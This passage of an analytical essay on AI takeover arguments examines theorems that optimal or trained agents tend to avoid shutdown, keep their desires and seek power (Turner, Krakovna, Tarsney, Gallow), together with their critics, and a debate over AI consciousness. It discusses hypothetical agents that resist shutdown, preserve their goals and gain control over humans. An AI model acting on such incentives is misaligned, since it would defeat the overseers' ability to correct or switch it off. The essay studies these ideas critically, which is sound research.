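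Steps 2 and 4 do not fit together well. The mismatch in step 4 arises because the theory implies that the table isn't conscious, while the table's outputs suggest that it is. But by step 2 the table isn't conscious, so the theory is right and the inference from outputs is wrong. Hoel could reply that if outputs are such poor evidence, we have no reason to think that language models are conscious. That is a reasonable point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't prove that they aren't conscious.

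The assumption in step 2 is also open to question. Hoel justifies it by saying that otherwise there would be no scientifically informative theory of consciousness. jacktlab compares this to scientists in the age of spirit mediums rejecting the theory that ghosts don't exist because it would leave them without an informative theory of ghosts. jacktlab says the argument simply assumes that two serious positions are false: interactionist dualism, and illusionism, which holds that there is nothing to consciousness beyond the processes that make us report it. Hoel replied in the comments that both positions are extreme, and that language models wouldn't be conscious under either. That may be so, but showing it would take a separate argument. Hoel also offers a weaker wording that avoids the assumption, which is that no informative, testable theory could classify language models as conscious. This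 is a claim about what science can establish, and it could be true even if the models are conscious.

Another critic, julianrdcosta, objects in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a table for inputs only 100 pieces long would need about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hoel says known methods could in principle carry out each substitution, perhaps even with current technology for a small enough model, but for a large model the experiment that is supposed to falsify the theory can't take place.

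### An argument that conscious AI is inevitable

The theoretical computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum reach a very different conclusion in *AI Consciousness is Inevitable* (2024). They describe a machine based on the psychologist Bernard Baars's comparison of the mind to a theatre, in which a few items at a time appear on a stage before a large unconscious audience.

The audience in their Conscious Turing Machine consists of 2²⁴ processors, about 17 million. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a small chunk of information with a positive or negative number for its importance. The chunks compete in a knockout tournament in which chance decides each match. In the simplest version, a chunk's probability of winning the tournament is proportional to the size of its number. If only three chunks have nonzero numbers, with sizes 6, 3 and 1, they win with probabilities of 60%, 30%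 and 10%. The winner goes on stage, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors at once.

The machine builds up an inner language from past broadcasts. Blum and Blum imagine a newborn machine that needs oxygen. A gauge submits chunks with increasingly negative numbers until one wins and is broadcast. Every processor must then try to make the number less negative, and since none has a method for doing this, they try everything. The limbs flail and the machine cries out, and the cry opens the lungs. A pointer to the gauge's broadcast becomes the machine's first word for pain, and later words for pain build on it. "Unpacking" a chunk means looking up the earlier broadcasts its words point to.

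The first of two axioms is that when all processors receive a broadcast simultaneously, this "evokes" a unitary experience in the machine. The second is that when they all unpack it, this evokes a unique subjective experience, whose intensity depends on the chunk's number. The theorem is that a machine has a unique, unitary subjective experience when it receives and unpacks a broadcast.

The proof is correct and takes only a few lines, because the axioms already contain everything controversial. Someone who doubts that a machine can feel pain will doubt the second axiom for the same reason. If "evokes a subjective experience" were replaced with "evokes no experience", the machine would still flail and cry exactly as before. Defining a strong AI as one that wants control and can get it assumes the conclusion in the same way.

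Blum and Blum support their case with the theorem and with arguments that the machine is simple, that it reproduces phenomena such as blindsight (responding to things one isn't aware of seeing), and that it agrees in outline with many leading theories of consciousness. They call AI consciousness inevitable because the machine is "clearly buildable". But if it is buildable and their axioms are true, it follows only that a conscious AI is possible, because someone would still have to build it.

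Blum and Blum conflict with Hoel because the two sides require different things of a theory of consciousness. Two machines, one of them a Conscious Turing Machine, could have the same outputs but completely different interiors. Blum and Blum say that consciousness depends on "what's under the hood", and that changing the key internal processes would generally change the experience. Hoel requires theories to survive a test against outputs, so he regards a theory that distinguishes the two machines by their interiors as already false. Blum and Blum require a simple model that fits what scientists believe about human consciousness, and a model can do that without passing Hoel's test.

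Both theorems could nevertheless be true, because Hoel's covers only systems that have stopped learning, and the Conscious Turing Machine learns for as long as it runs. Checking the derivations would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which requirements a theory of consciousness should meet.

### Which concepts a proof can drop

A proof of takeover would not need to settle this dispute. One way to test whether an argument needs a disputed concept is to rewrite it without the word, describing only what the systems and the people around them do. If every step still holds, the argument does not need the concept.

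The lookup table in Hoel's substitutions gives, by construction, the same output as the language model for every input. If connecting the model to the internet would lead to a takeover, then so would connecting the table, if we ignore its impossible size. This holds whether or not either of them is conscious, so the argument doesn't need to mention consciousness. It doesn't need free will in Conway and Kochen's sense either, as the AI with the spin-measuring device illustrates.

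If consciousness has effects of its own, there may be no unconscious system that behaves exactly like a conscious one, in which case the check is unavailable. But a proof can then refer to the effect instead of to consciousness. For instance, if only conscious beings can plan years ahead, the proof can use the premise that the AI can plan years ahead. Consciousness would still matter to whether people can build such an AI, but the rest of the argument could proceed without defining it.

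Whether an argument can drop a concept depends on the conclusion. "It would be wrong to delete this AI" may be true of a system that suffers and false of one that behaves identically but feels nothing. An argument for that conclusion needs the concept of consciousness, however badly defined it is.

We can't drop "control" from an argument about takeover. In the earlier case of AI systems that humans could switch off but never will, we can describe everything the machines and the people do and still disagree about whether the machines are in control. Any description that settles the question is itself a definition of control. Premise 3, that an AI's utilities will favour gaining control over leaving humans in charge, also needs a definition. Proving it requires specifying what an AI has more of after gaining control than before.

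## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

An AI that gains control has more options, because it can bring about outcomes that were out of reach while humans could switch it off. Having more options helps with nearly any goal. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some means, such as survival and resources, serve almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals will probably pursue the same means. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole planet into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun reply that people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines.

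Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to prove theorems where others had argued from intuition. In the 2021 version, they prove that in many environments "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and to avoid being shut down. If this carried over to real AI systems, it would support premise 3 of the takeover argument, that an AI's utilities will favour gaining control.

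### A world with eight states

The model is a *Markov decision process*, which represents an agent making a series of decisions. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state. A reward function normally completes the model, but Turner and colleagues leave it out at first because they want to know which behaviour is optimal across many reward functions in the same world.

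The paper's main example has eight states. From Start, the agent can go to Off, where it stays forever, or it can go left or right through a door that locks behind it. On the left, a hall L₀ leads to two rooms, L₁ and L₂. The agent can stay in L₁ indefinitely, but from L₂ it has to go straight back to L₁. On the right, a hall R₀ leads to rooms R₁ and R₂, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

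A policy's *visit distribution* counts the agent's visits to each state, with later visits shrunk by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, staying in L₁ from now on gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits to L₁. Alternating between L₁ and L₂ gives about 5.3 visits to L₁ and 4.7 to L₂. Multiplying the visits to each state by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. The agent's options at a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there. It has one option at Off, two at L₁, and three at R₁, where it can stay, move to R₂ and stay there, or alternate between the two.

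Alternating between R₁ and R₂ is never the only optimal policy, because the agent does at least as well by staying in whichever room has the higher reward. Such options don't matter for the theorems. The example also shows that a reward function over states can single out only some behaviours as optimal, whereas a utility function over whole histories can single out any behaviour, as with the agent whose taste in fruit depended on the time of day.

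### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s) be the highest total discounted reward that the agent can get from state s under a reward function R. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where the average is over some distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that. The factor in front turns the total, which would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into a kind of reward per step.

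Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. At Off the agent gets the same reward at every step, so POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. At R₁ the agent can choose the better of two rewards and receive it from then on, so POWER is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one exceeds x with probability 1 − x². The average of a random number between 0 and 1 is the area under this curve from 0 to 1, which here is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For n draws the same reasoning gives n/(n + 1), so three rooms would give 3/4 and nine would give 9/10, with each further option adding less than the one before.

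L₁ comes in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), because the agent can visit L₂ only every other step. The table gives the values for a very patient agent, with γ close to 1. The last column gives the probability, under the same random rewards, that each destination is best for an agent maximising its long-run average reward.

| Destination | POWER there | Chance of being the best choice |
|---|---|---|
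| Off | 1/2 | 24% |
| Left | 7/12, or about 0.58 | 29% |
| Right | 2/3 | 47% |

So shutdown is the worst choice on average, but not a hopeless one. These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every reward function in it gives 1 for being at Off and 0 for everything else, no state has more POWER than Off, and the rooms have none. A theorem that covers all distributions therefore cannot be about POWER under just one of them.

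### What "most" means

The solution is to shuffle the rewards. Any reward function for this world is a list of eight numbers, one for each state. If the numbers are all different, there are 40,320 ways to assign them to the states. The set of these arrangements is called the *orbit* of the reward function. Turner and colleagues define "right beats left for most reward functions" to mean that, in every orbit, right is strictly better in at least as many arrangements as left is. They define "most" for distributions in the same way.

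The proof matches L₀ with R₀, L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂, so that everything the agent can do on the left corresponds to something it can do on the right. Suppose an arrangement of rewards makes left strictly better, and we swap the rewards of each matching pair. The right side now offers at least as much as the left side did before, since it contains a copy of every option on the left. The left side now offers at most what the right side did before. So right is strictly better after the swap. Swapping never turns two different arrangements into the same one, so each arrangement that favours left has its own partner that favours right, and at least as many arrangements favour right as favour left.

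This allows a tie. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, left is best in three of the eight arrangements and right in another three. In other orbits, right is best more often because the agent can stay in R₂ but not in L₂. For example, if L₂ has a reward of 10 and R₁ has 9, a patient agent goes right, because it can earn 9 at every step there but 10 only every other step on the left. After the swap, the 10 is on R₂ and the 9 on L₁, and the agent goes right again.

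The general theorems apply to any finite Markov decision process with suitable symmetries:

- If the options at one state contain a relabelled copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, whatever γ is.
- If the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action tends to be optimal, whatever γ is, provided that the agent can't reach the states in question some other way.
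- An agent that maximises its long-run average reward cares only about the loops in which it can spend the rest of time. If one set of loops contains a relabelled copy of another, the agent tends to end up in the first, provided that the remaining loops pass through different states.

The third theorem needs much less symmetry than the others, and the result about shutdown follows from it. Shutdown is a loop with a single state. If the agent could also stay in some other state for ever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in a loop other than shutdown. In Pac-Man, if a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads only to the "game over" screen, while other directions lead to thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual scoring.

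However, the argument applies equally to any other single state in which the robot would stay for ever. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot maximising its average reward also tends not to idle for ever in any particular spot in the middle of a room. It would also tend to avoid a single state in which it has conquered the world and nothing changes afterwards. The theorem shows that optimal policies tend to lead to large sets of outcomes rather than small ones, and whether the large set contains anything dangerous depends on the environment.

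### Power as a detour

Optimal agents need not head for the states with the most POWER, because some of those states are "just too out-of-the-way". Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), explained this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had noticed a problem with an earlier interpretation of the results. In the paper's example, you can go to college and then take up one of two careers, or go to a trade school that leads to a third. Trade school gives you more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, because you can still go to college afterward and so all three careers remain open. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, one of the two college careers is best in two cases out of three, and then you should go straight to college.

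POWER also assumes that the agent can find the optimal policy. Some policy has you buying the winning lottery ticket, so the formula counts the jackpot among your options even though you don't know which ticket to buy. An appendix by Turner and colleagues therefore defines a second version, based on the best policy the agent knows. Their example has five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among 10^(10^10). With uniform rewards, an agent that knows nothing about this world has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy states, and to 5/6 if it can reach all five. The second version is closer to the ordinary concept of power, which depends partly on what the agent knows.

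Turner and colleagues write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humans needs premises that aren't in the theorems.

### Agents that do not optimise

No real AI system is optimal in any complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the proof requires that changing the agent's settings can change what it chooses, so the result can also apply to agents that aren't optimal.

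They reduce Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost eats the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The ghost gets the 10 in two of them, so an agent that maximises utility chooses the ghost in two cases and fruit in four. But an agent that picks its lowest-ranked outcome also gets fruit in four of the six cases, and so does one that picks the middle outcome. Even an agent that ignores utilities, and chooses the ghost only when a die shows 1, gets fruit most of the time.

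Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure *retargetable* from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever some setting leads it to choose A, a permutation of that setting leads it to choose B. If there are n such permutations, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then in every orbit at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. An agent that runs into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

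Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. The player can reach a far greater number of different screens in 1,000 steps by leaving the first room than by staying in it. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000 will therefore leave. DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so rewards outside the room can't influence what it learns and it can't be retargeted to go there. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably can be. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train a system for many different tasks. They add that the agents of 2022 were harmless only because they could not learn complicated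 enough plans.

Language models seem to fit this description well, because a different prompt gives them a different task, but the theorem also requires the permuted settings to be among the settings under consideration. People's instructions don't meet that condition. If we take a request to water the tomatoes and shuffle the value of watered tomatoes with that of every other arrangement of the garden, nearly all the results are instructions that nobody would ever give. The theorem applies to the full set of permutations, so it doesn't establish how an AI would behave on the small part that people actually use.

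### Agents after training

Training might favour some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this by considering the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent on the game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit this training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

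Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation where it can either shut down or reach n other states that it could keep revisiting. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, its reward for shutdown must be higher than its reward for any of those n states, because the agent would receive the shutdown reward only once and the others repeatedly. Swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for any one of those states produces a goal that makes it optimal to stay on. The swap changes rewards only for states that never occurred in training, so the new goal fits the training data equally well. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour avoiding it, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with the training data lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If n is 9, that is at least 90%.

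Krakovna and Kramar's result depends mainly on two of their stated assumptions. One is that rewards are never negative. If every state had a reward of −1, an agent would receive that −1 once for shutting down but repeatedly for staying on, so it would shut down under every permutation. Turner and colleagues don't need this assumption, because in their model Off gives its reward at every step, like any other state.

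The second is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with each one equally likely. What the agent values in new situations then has nothing to do with what it learned to value in old ones. The no free lunch theorems rely on a similar equal weighting. Neural networks do carry over what they have learned to new cases, which is how they can label photographs they have never seen. They sometimes carry over the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent did, but running to the end of the level is a systematic mistake, not a random draw from all possible goals. The theorem shows that the training data alone don't rule out goals that favour avoiding shutdown. How often training produces such goals depends on how networks generalise, which the theorem leaves out.

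*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an earlier model, which is about resources instead of options. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modeled a universe divided into regions, with an agent that adds up its utility over all of them. They proved that the agent will strip a region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources to gain utility elsewhere. If it cares about the region to a limited degree, it will still strip it when the gain elsewhere is large enough. In their toy universe, the agent can destroy a useful bit in one region to create one in another, so an agent that values bits at 2 in the human region and at 5 elsewhere will strip the human region. Thorstad replies that designers could give the human region the greatest weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial answer, which is that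 an agent that cares a lot about our region may still fill it with things we don't want. But that answer relies on a claim about what AIs will value, which their theorems don't establish.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tests the shutdown result by replacing Off with Dreamland, a large network of states that are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other, but it can never leave.

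If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do on the left or on the right, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the eight-state world, with uniform random rewards, Off is the best choice for a patient agent 24% of the time. If we replace Off with ten dream states, any of which the agent can stay in, entering Dreamland is best about 76% of the time, and POWER there is 10/11. This change only gives the agent more ways of doing nothing, so it makes the agent no safer or more dangerous in any ordinary sense.

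Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. Defenders of the theorem can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then offering every AI a Dreamland would easily solve the problem. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much the same and value them about equally. He finds this second answer quite plausible, but it means giving up the counting method that the original conclusion about shutdown depends on.

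This solution is harder than it looks. A real Dreamland would run on a computer that somebody outside could unplug, so an agent planning a long and varied dream would have a reason to secure the power supply first. It could also use control of the outside world to build a bigger Dreamland. And a company that pays for an AI wants it to work, so the company would train it until it preferred working to dreaming.

 

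The more promising defence is that an agent would value all the dream states alike, since this supports the conclusion without counting states. Suppose an AI's goal is to build houses. It can't build any while it is off or in Dreamland, so it has a reason to avoid both, however many states Dreamland has. The same is true of most goals that concern the outside world. This is a good argument for instrumental convergence, and it is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. But it assumes something about what the AI cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

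### Shuffled values

Thorstad's other main objection is that permuting an agent's values doesn't tell us what the agent will do. Suppose that in the eight-state world an agent gives Off a value of 3, L₁ and L₂ a value of 2, R₁ and R₂ a value of 1, and everything else 0. This agent shuts itself down. It would go right if we swapped the values of Off and R₂, and left if we swapped those of Off and L₁. But the agent acts on the values it has, so these hypothetical swaps don't affect its decision.

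The permutations could still matter if the agent could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad doubts this, and gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who likes robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky not to be that person. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added to his options, a crime has the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations, up from one of two, but he is no more likely to commit a crime than before.

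Turner and colleagues could reply that permutations are a fair way to represent ignorance. If we knew which rewards an agent's goal contained but not which states they belonged to, we should expect the agent to avoid shutdown. They acknowledge that we know more than that, because designers try to specify good reward functions, and some permutations may be more likely than others. They suggest that it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking. That may well be true, but we can't tell how hard it is by counting permutations.

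The dispute then depends on how well training instils values. Thorstad thinks that even imperfect moral learning would be enough for a superintelligent system to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that models understand such things, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model can tell right from wrong in an obvious case, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do when nobody has asked. Turner (2022) had already argued in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that an AI may know perfectly well what we wanted and still not do it.

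Thorstad also says that no known case of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to the scale that a catastrophe would require. This is correct, but no system so far has been able to disempower humanity, so we would not expect to have seen such a case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to instrumental convergence, and uses decision trees to seek more general results.

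### Turner's reassessment

Turner's view of the theorems changed a great deal. In the 2022 dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Turner also put the probability that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, but didn't present the full case for that number there.

In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that had introduced the early results. In the note, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" and says it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning".

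The theorems of 2021 are about policies that are optimal for a given reward function, so they are relevant to a trained system only if training produces something that tries to maximise its reward. Turner came to think that this assumption rests on a misunderstanding of what a reward does. During training, the reward determines how the algorithm adjusts the network's weights, and so strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for getting coins, but training strengthened its habit of running to the end of the level. An optimal policy for the coin reward would have gone to the coin wherever it was, so a theorem about optimal policies would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

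The same note describes the work on retargetability as more realistic, because it moved away from optimal policies. Turner has also said that the theorems have interesting implications for goals that a system represents internally and uses in planning. To apply them that way, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each such goal, and shuffling rewards does not give those probabilities.

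## Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume an agent that collects rewards state by state in a world with fixed rules. An AI might instead care only about the final outcome, and it might face just a few large decisions. In June 2025 the philosopher Christian Tarsney set out a more general framework in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney wanted to know how much we can predict about an agent if we know only that it chooses good means to its ends, whatever those are.

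### Decision trees and random utilities

A decision tree maps the choices an agent may face. At some branching points the agent chooses the path, and at others chance determines it, with fixed probabilities. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, and Tarsney assumes there are at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at every choice point, so each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes.

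Suppose a city council will put a park, a library or a car park on an empty plot, and an AI system can influence the decision. If it does nothing, each outcome has a probability of 1/3. If it lobbies for the park, the park's probability might rise to 60% and the other two might fall to 20% each. Each such set of probabilities is a lottery, and the system has more lotteries to choose from when it can lobby for any outcome than when it can only watch.

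Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. Since we don't know the utility function, we treat it as a random draw from some distribution that meets three conditions:

- Symmetry: shuffling the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change how probable they are. Utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the park, the library and the car park are as likely as 0, 1 and 0.5.
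- Regularity: the distribution gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, as long as the region has a volume above zero.
- Non-uniformity: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would in effect have no goals.

Tarsney calls such an agent a random agent. It picks at random between two equally good options. Many distributions satisfy the conditions, and a result counts only if it holds for all of them.

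Suppose an agent chooses between two situations, and some relation, such as "gives more power than", ranks one above the other. The relation is *weakly* instrumentally convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent always chooses it with probability 1.

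### Four ways to have more power

In this framework an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. With three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes. The lotteries available in a situation form a region of the triangle. This region has no dents or holes, because an agent that can get two lotteries can also get any mixture of them by randomising.

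"Wider" can mean four things:

| Relation | A gives more power than B if | Strongest standard it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers all of B's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | B's region lies wholly inside A's, without touching the edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabelling B's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabelling B's outcomes | Strict |

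The proof for inclusion has two steps. First, whatever the agent likes best in B, it can also get in A, so it never strictly prefers B. Second, if A offers some lottery outside B's region, we can draw a straight line with that lottery on one side and all of B on the other. Some utility function increases across this line toward the extra lottery, and so ranks it above everything in B. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and by regularity they together have some positive probability p. The agent therefore chooses A with probability at least p + (1 − p)/2, which is more than half.

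For interiority, take the agent's favourite lottery in B. It lies in the interior of A's region, so A also offers every lottery close to it. If the agent prefers one outcome to another, moving a little probability from the worse outcome to the better one gives a lottery that the agent likes more and that A still offers. Every agent with any preferences therefore chooses A.

These short proofs cover several of the goals on Bostrom's list, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent gets whatever lottery follows from its doing nothing. If it survives, it can still do nothing, so survival offers that lottery and others. Free information works similarly, because the agent can ignore it. General-purpose resources such as money or computing power may widen the region in every direction, as interiority requires. If A beats B by interiority, any agent with preferences would also accept some small chance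 of an outcome it dislikes to have A instead of B.

However, real options are rarely nested like this. Most choices close off something that the alternatives leave open, so neither region contains the other. Relabelling lets us compare more situations, since it counts the power to get a park as equal to the power to get a library, but it also weakens the results. Suppose the first option is a fixed lottery with probabilities of 1/2 for the park, 1/3 for the library and 1/6 for the car park, and the second is a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the park and the library in the first option gives a lottery that the second includes, so the second gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the car park has a probability of 1/6 throughout, so the agent takes the first option if it prefers the park to the library and the second if it prefers the library.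 These preferences are equally likely, and the extra lottery doesn't change which option the agent takes, because it only helps agents that would have taken the second option anyway.

Permuted interiority avoids this problem. By symmetry, a random agent is as likely to prefer B to its relabelled copy as the other way round. But A offers everything in the copy, plus options slightly beyond it in every direction, so some agents that slightly prefer B to the copy will still choose A. This makes a random agent more likely to choose A than B, though an agent may still choose B if it strongly wants something that only B makes likely.

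### Why no ranking covers every case

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations is instrumentally convergent. This means we can't assign every situation a number for its power such that a random agent always tends to choose the higher number.

Suppose the AI can influence the plot in one of two ways. A veto lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. A push lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the other two at 1/5 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that two agents can get.

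| Agent | Veto | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome (utilities 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Likes only one outcome (utilities 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The first agent only needs to avoid one outcome, such as the car park, and the veto guarantees that it will. The second wants one particular outcome, and the push makes that outcome more likely than the veto does.

In one distribution, nearly all agents are of the first type, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one an agent dislikes. This distribution is symmetric, and mixing in a small share of every other utility function makes it regular too. A random agent from it almost certainly takes the veto. If nearly all agents are of the second type instead, a random agent almost certainly takes the push. A complete ranking must place the veto above, below or level with the push, and each placement gives the wrong prediction for at least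 one of the two distributions.

Most agents are somewhere in between. If the utilities are 1, x and 0, the veto is worth (1 + x)/2 and the push (3 + x)/5, so the veto is better when x is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents take the veto. But ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer this distribution to the other symmetric ones. Turner and colleagues' POWER can be calculated for every state, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards.

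### Absolute power

Suppose a stronger push raises the chosen outcome's probability to q and splits the rest equally among the other outcomes. The agent prefers this push to the veto when x is below 2 − 1/q. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, a third of agents prefer the push when q is 60%, three quarters when q is 80%, and about 95% when q is 95%.

When q is 100%, the agent has what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation is better than this under any utility function, so the choice of distribution no longer matters. Absolute power is an idealisation, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. The agent that only dislikes the car park would still prefer the veto to a 95% push, though the push would give it an expected utility of 0.975. Tarsney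 allows for such cases, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most maximisers unless they can already expect something very good without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it.

How much these results predict therefore depends on how much power an AI could realistically get. If one system is far more capable than everyone else and has a good chance of near-absolute control, we can expect that prospect to tempt it under almost any goals. If many AI systems and institutions have similar strength, none of them can hope for near-absolute power. Seeking more power is then risky and rules out attractive alternatives, as a political career rules out a quiet private life, so we may be able to predict very little from instrumental convergence.

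A balanced world could still be unsafe, because the agents' behaviour would then depend on their actual goals, which could be bad. A balance can also break down. The result shows that premises 3 and 4 of the takeover argument are connected, because the more likely an AI is to succeed in gaining control, the wider the range of goals that would lead it to try.

An agent can also gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking it from anyone else. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another proposed. Each of them then has absolute power over the pizza. Gaining power requires taking it from others only to the extent that agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves for later work the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

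### Gallow's random desires

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from a similar starting point in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Gallow grants Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that an agent of any intelligence could have any desires, and imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random. Gallow assigns each way the world could turn out a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. These numbers all have the same expected value, are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount, and are independent, so knowing how much Sia likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much Sia likes the others.

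Tarsney can treat a library as the same outcome however the agent got it. Gallow's worlds also include what Sia did, so a world where Sia seizes power and then calculates digits of π differs from one where it only calculates. Sia might prefer the second because seizing power would take time away from the calculation.

In a single decision between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow finds three biases when there are more acts or a series of decisions.

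The first is towards acts that leave less to chance, if the desires follow a normal distribution. Suppose two acts each lead to a known world, and a third leads to one of four worlds with equal probability. Sia chooses each of the first two with a probability of about 36%, and the third with about 28%. The third act's expected utility is an average of four random numbers, so it tends to be middling and is less often the best or the worst. Gallow proves that when there are three acts, the probability that Sia chooses any given one is never below 25%.

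The second bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia will choose between prizes a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will certainly choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever of two worlds it prefers. If it changes them, it gets a third world, in which it has a and different desires. When the values Sia assigns to the three worlds all come from the same distribution, the best of the three is one of the first two with a probability of 2/3, so Sia usually keeps its desires.

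The third is towards acts that leave more choices for later. In a game with ten prizes, Sia is offered one each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. It must take the last prize if it gets that far. There is only a 10% chance that Sia takes the first prize, because that is the chance that the first is its favourite.

### Whether these biases are power-seeking

Gallow doubts that any of this amounts to dangerous power-seeking. It is often hard to predict what an agent would do after improving its own intelligence, so the first bias may count against self-improvement. A plan to eliminate humanity would also leave a lot to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. The bias towards more choices might favour keeping people around, since dealing with other agents requires decisions. That bias can also work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a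 safe option, after which the game ends, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia will tend to play.

In that example, however, the safe option leaves Sia alive with nothing further to decide. Outside such games, staying alive usually leaves an agent with more decisions to make. Gallow is still right that we have to know the decision an agent faces before we can say which way the bias pushes it.

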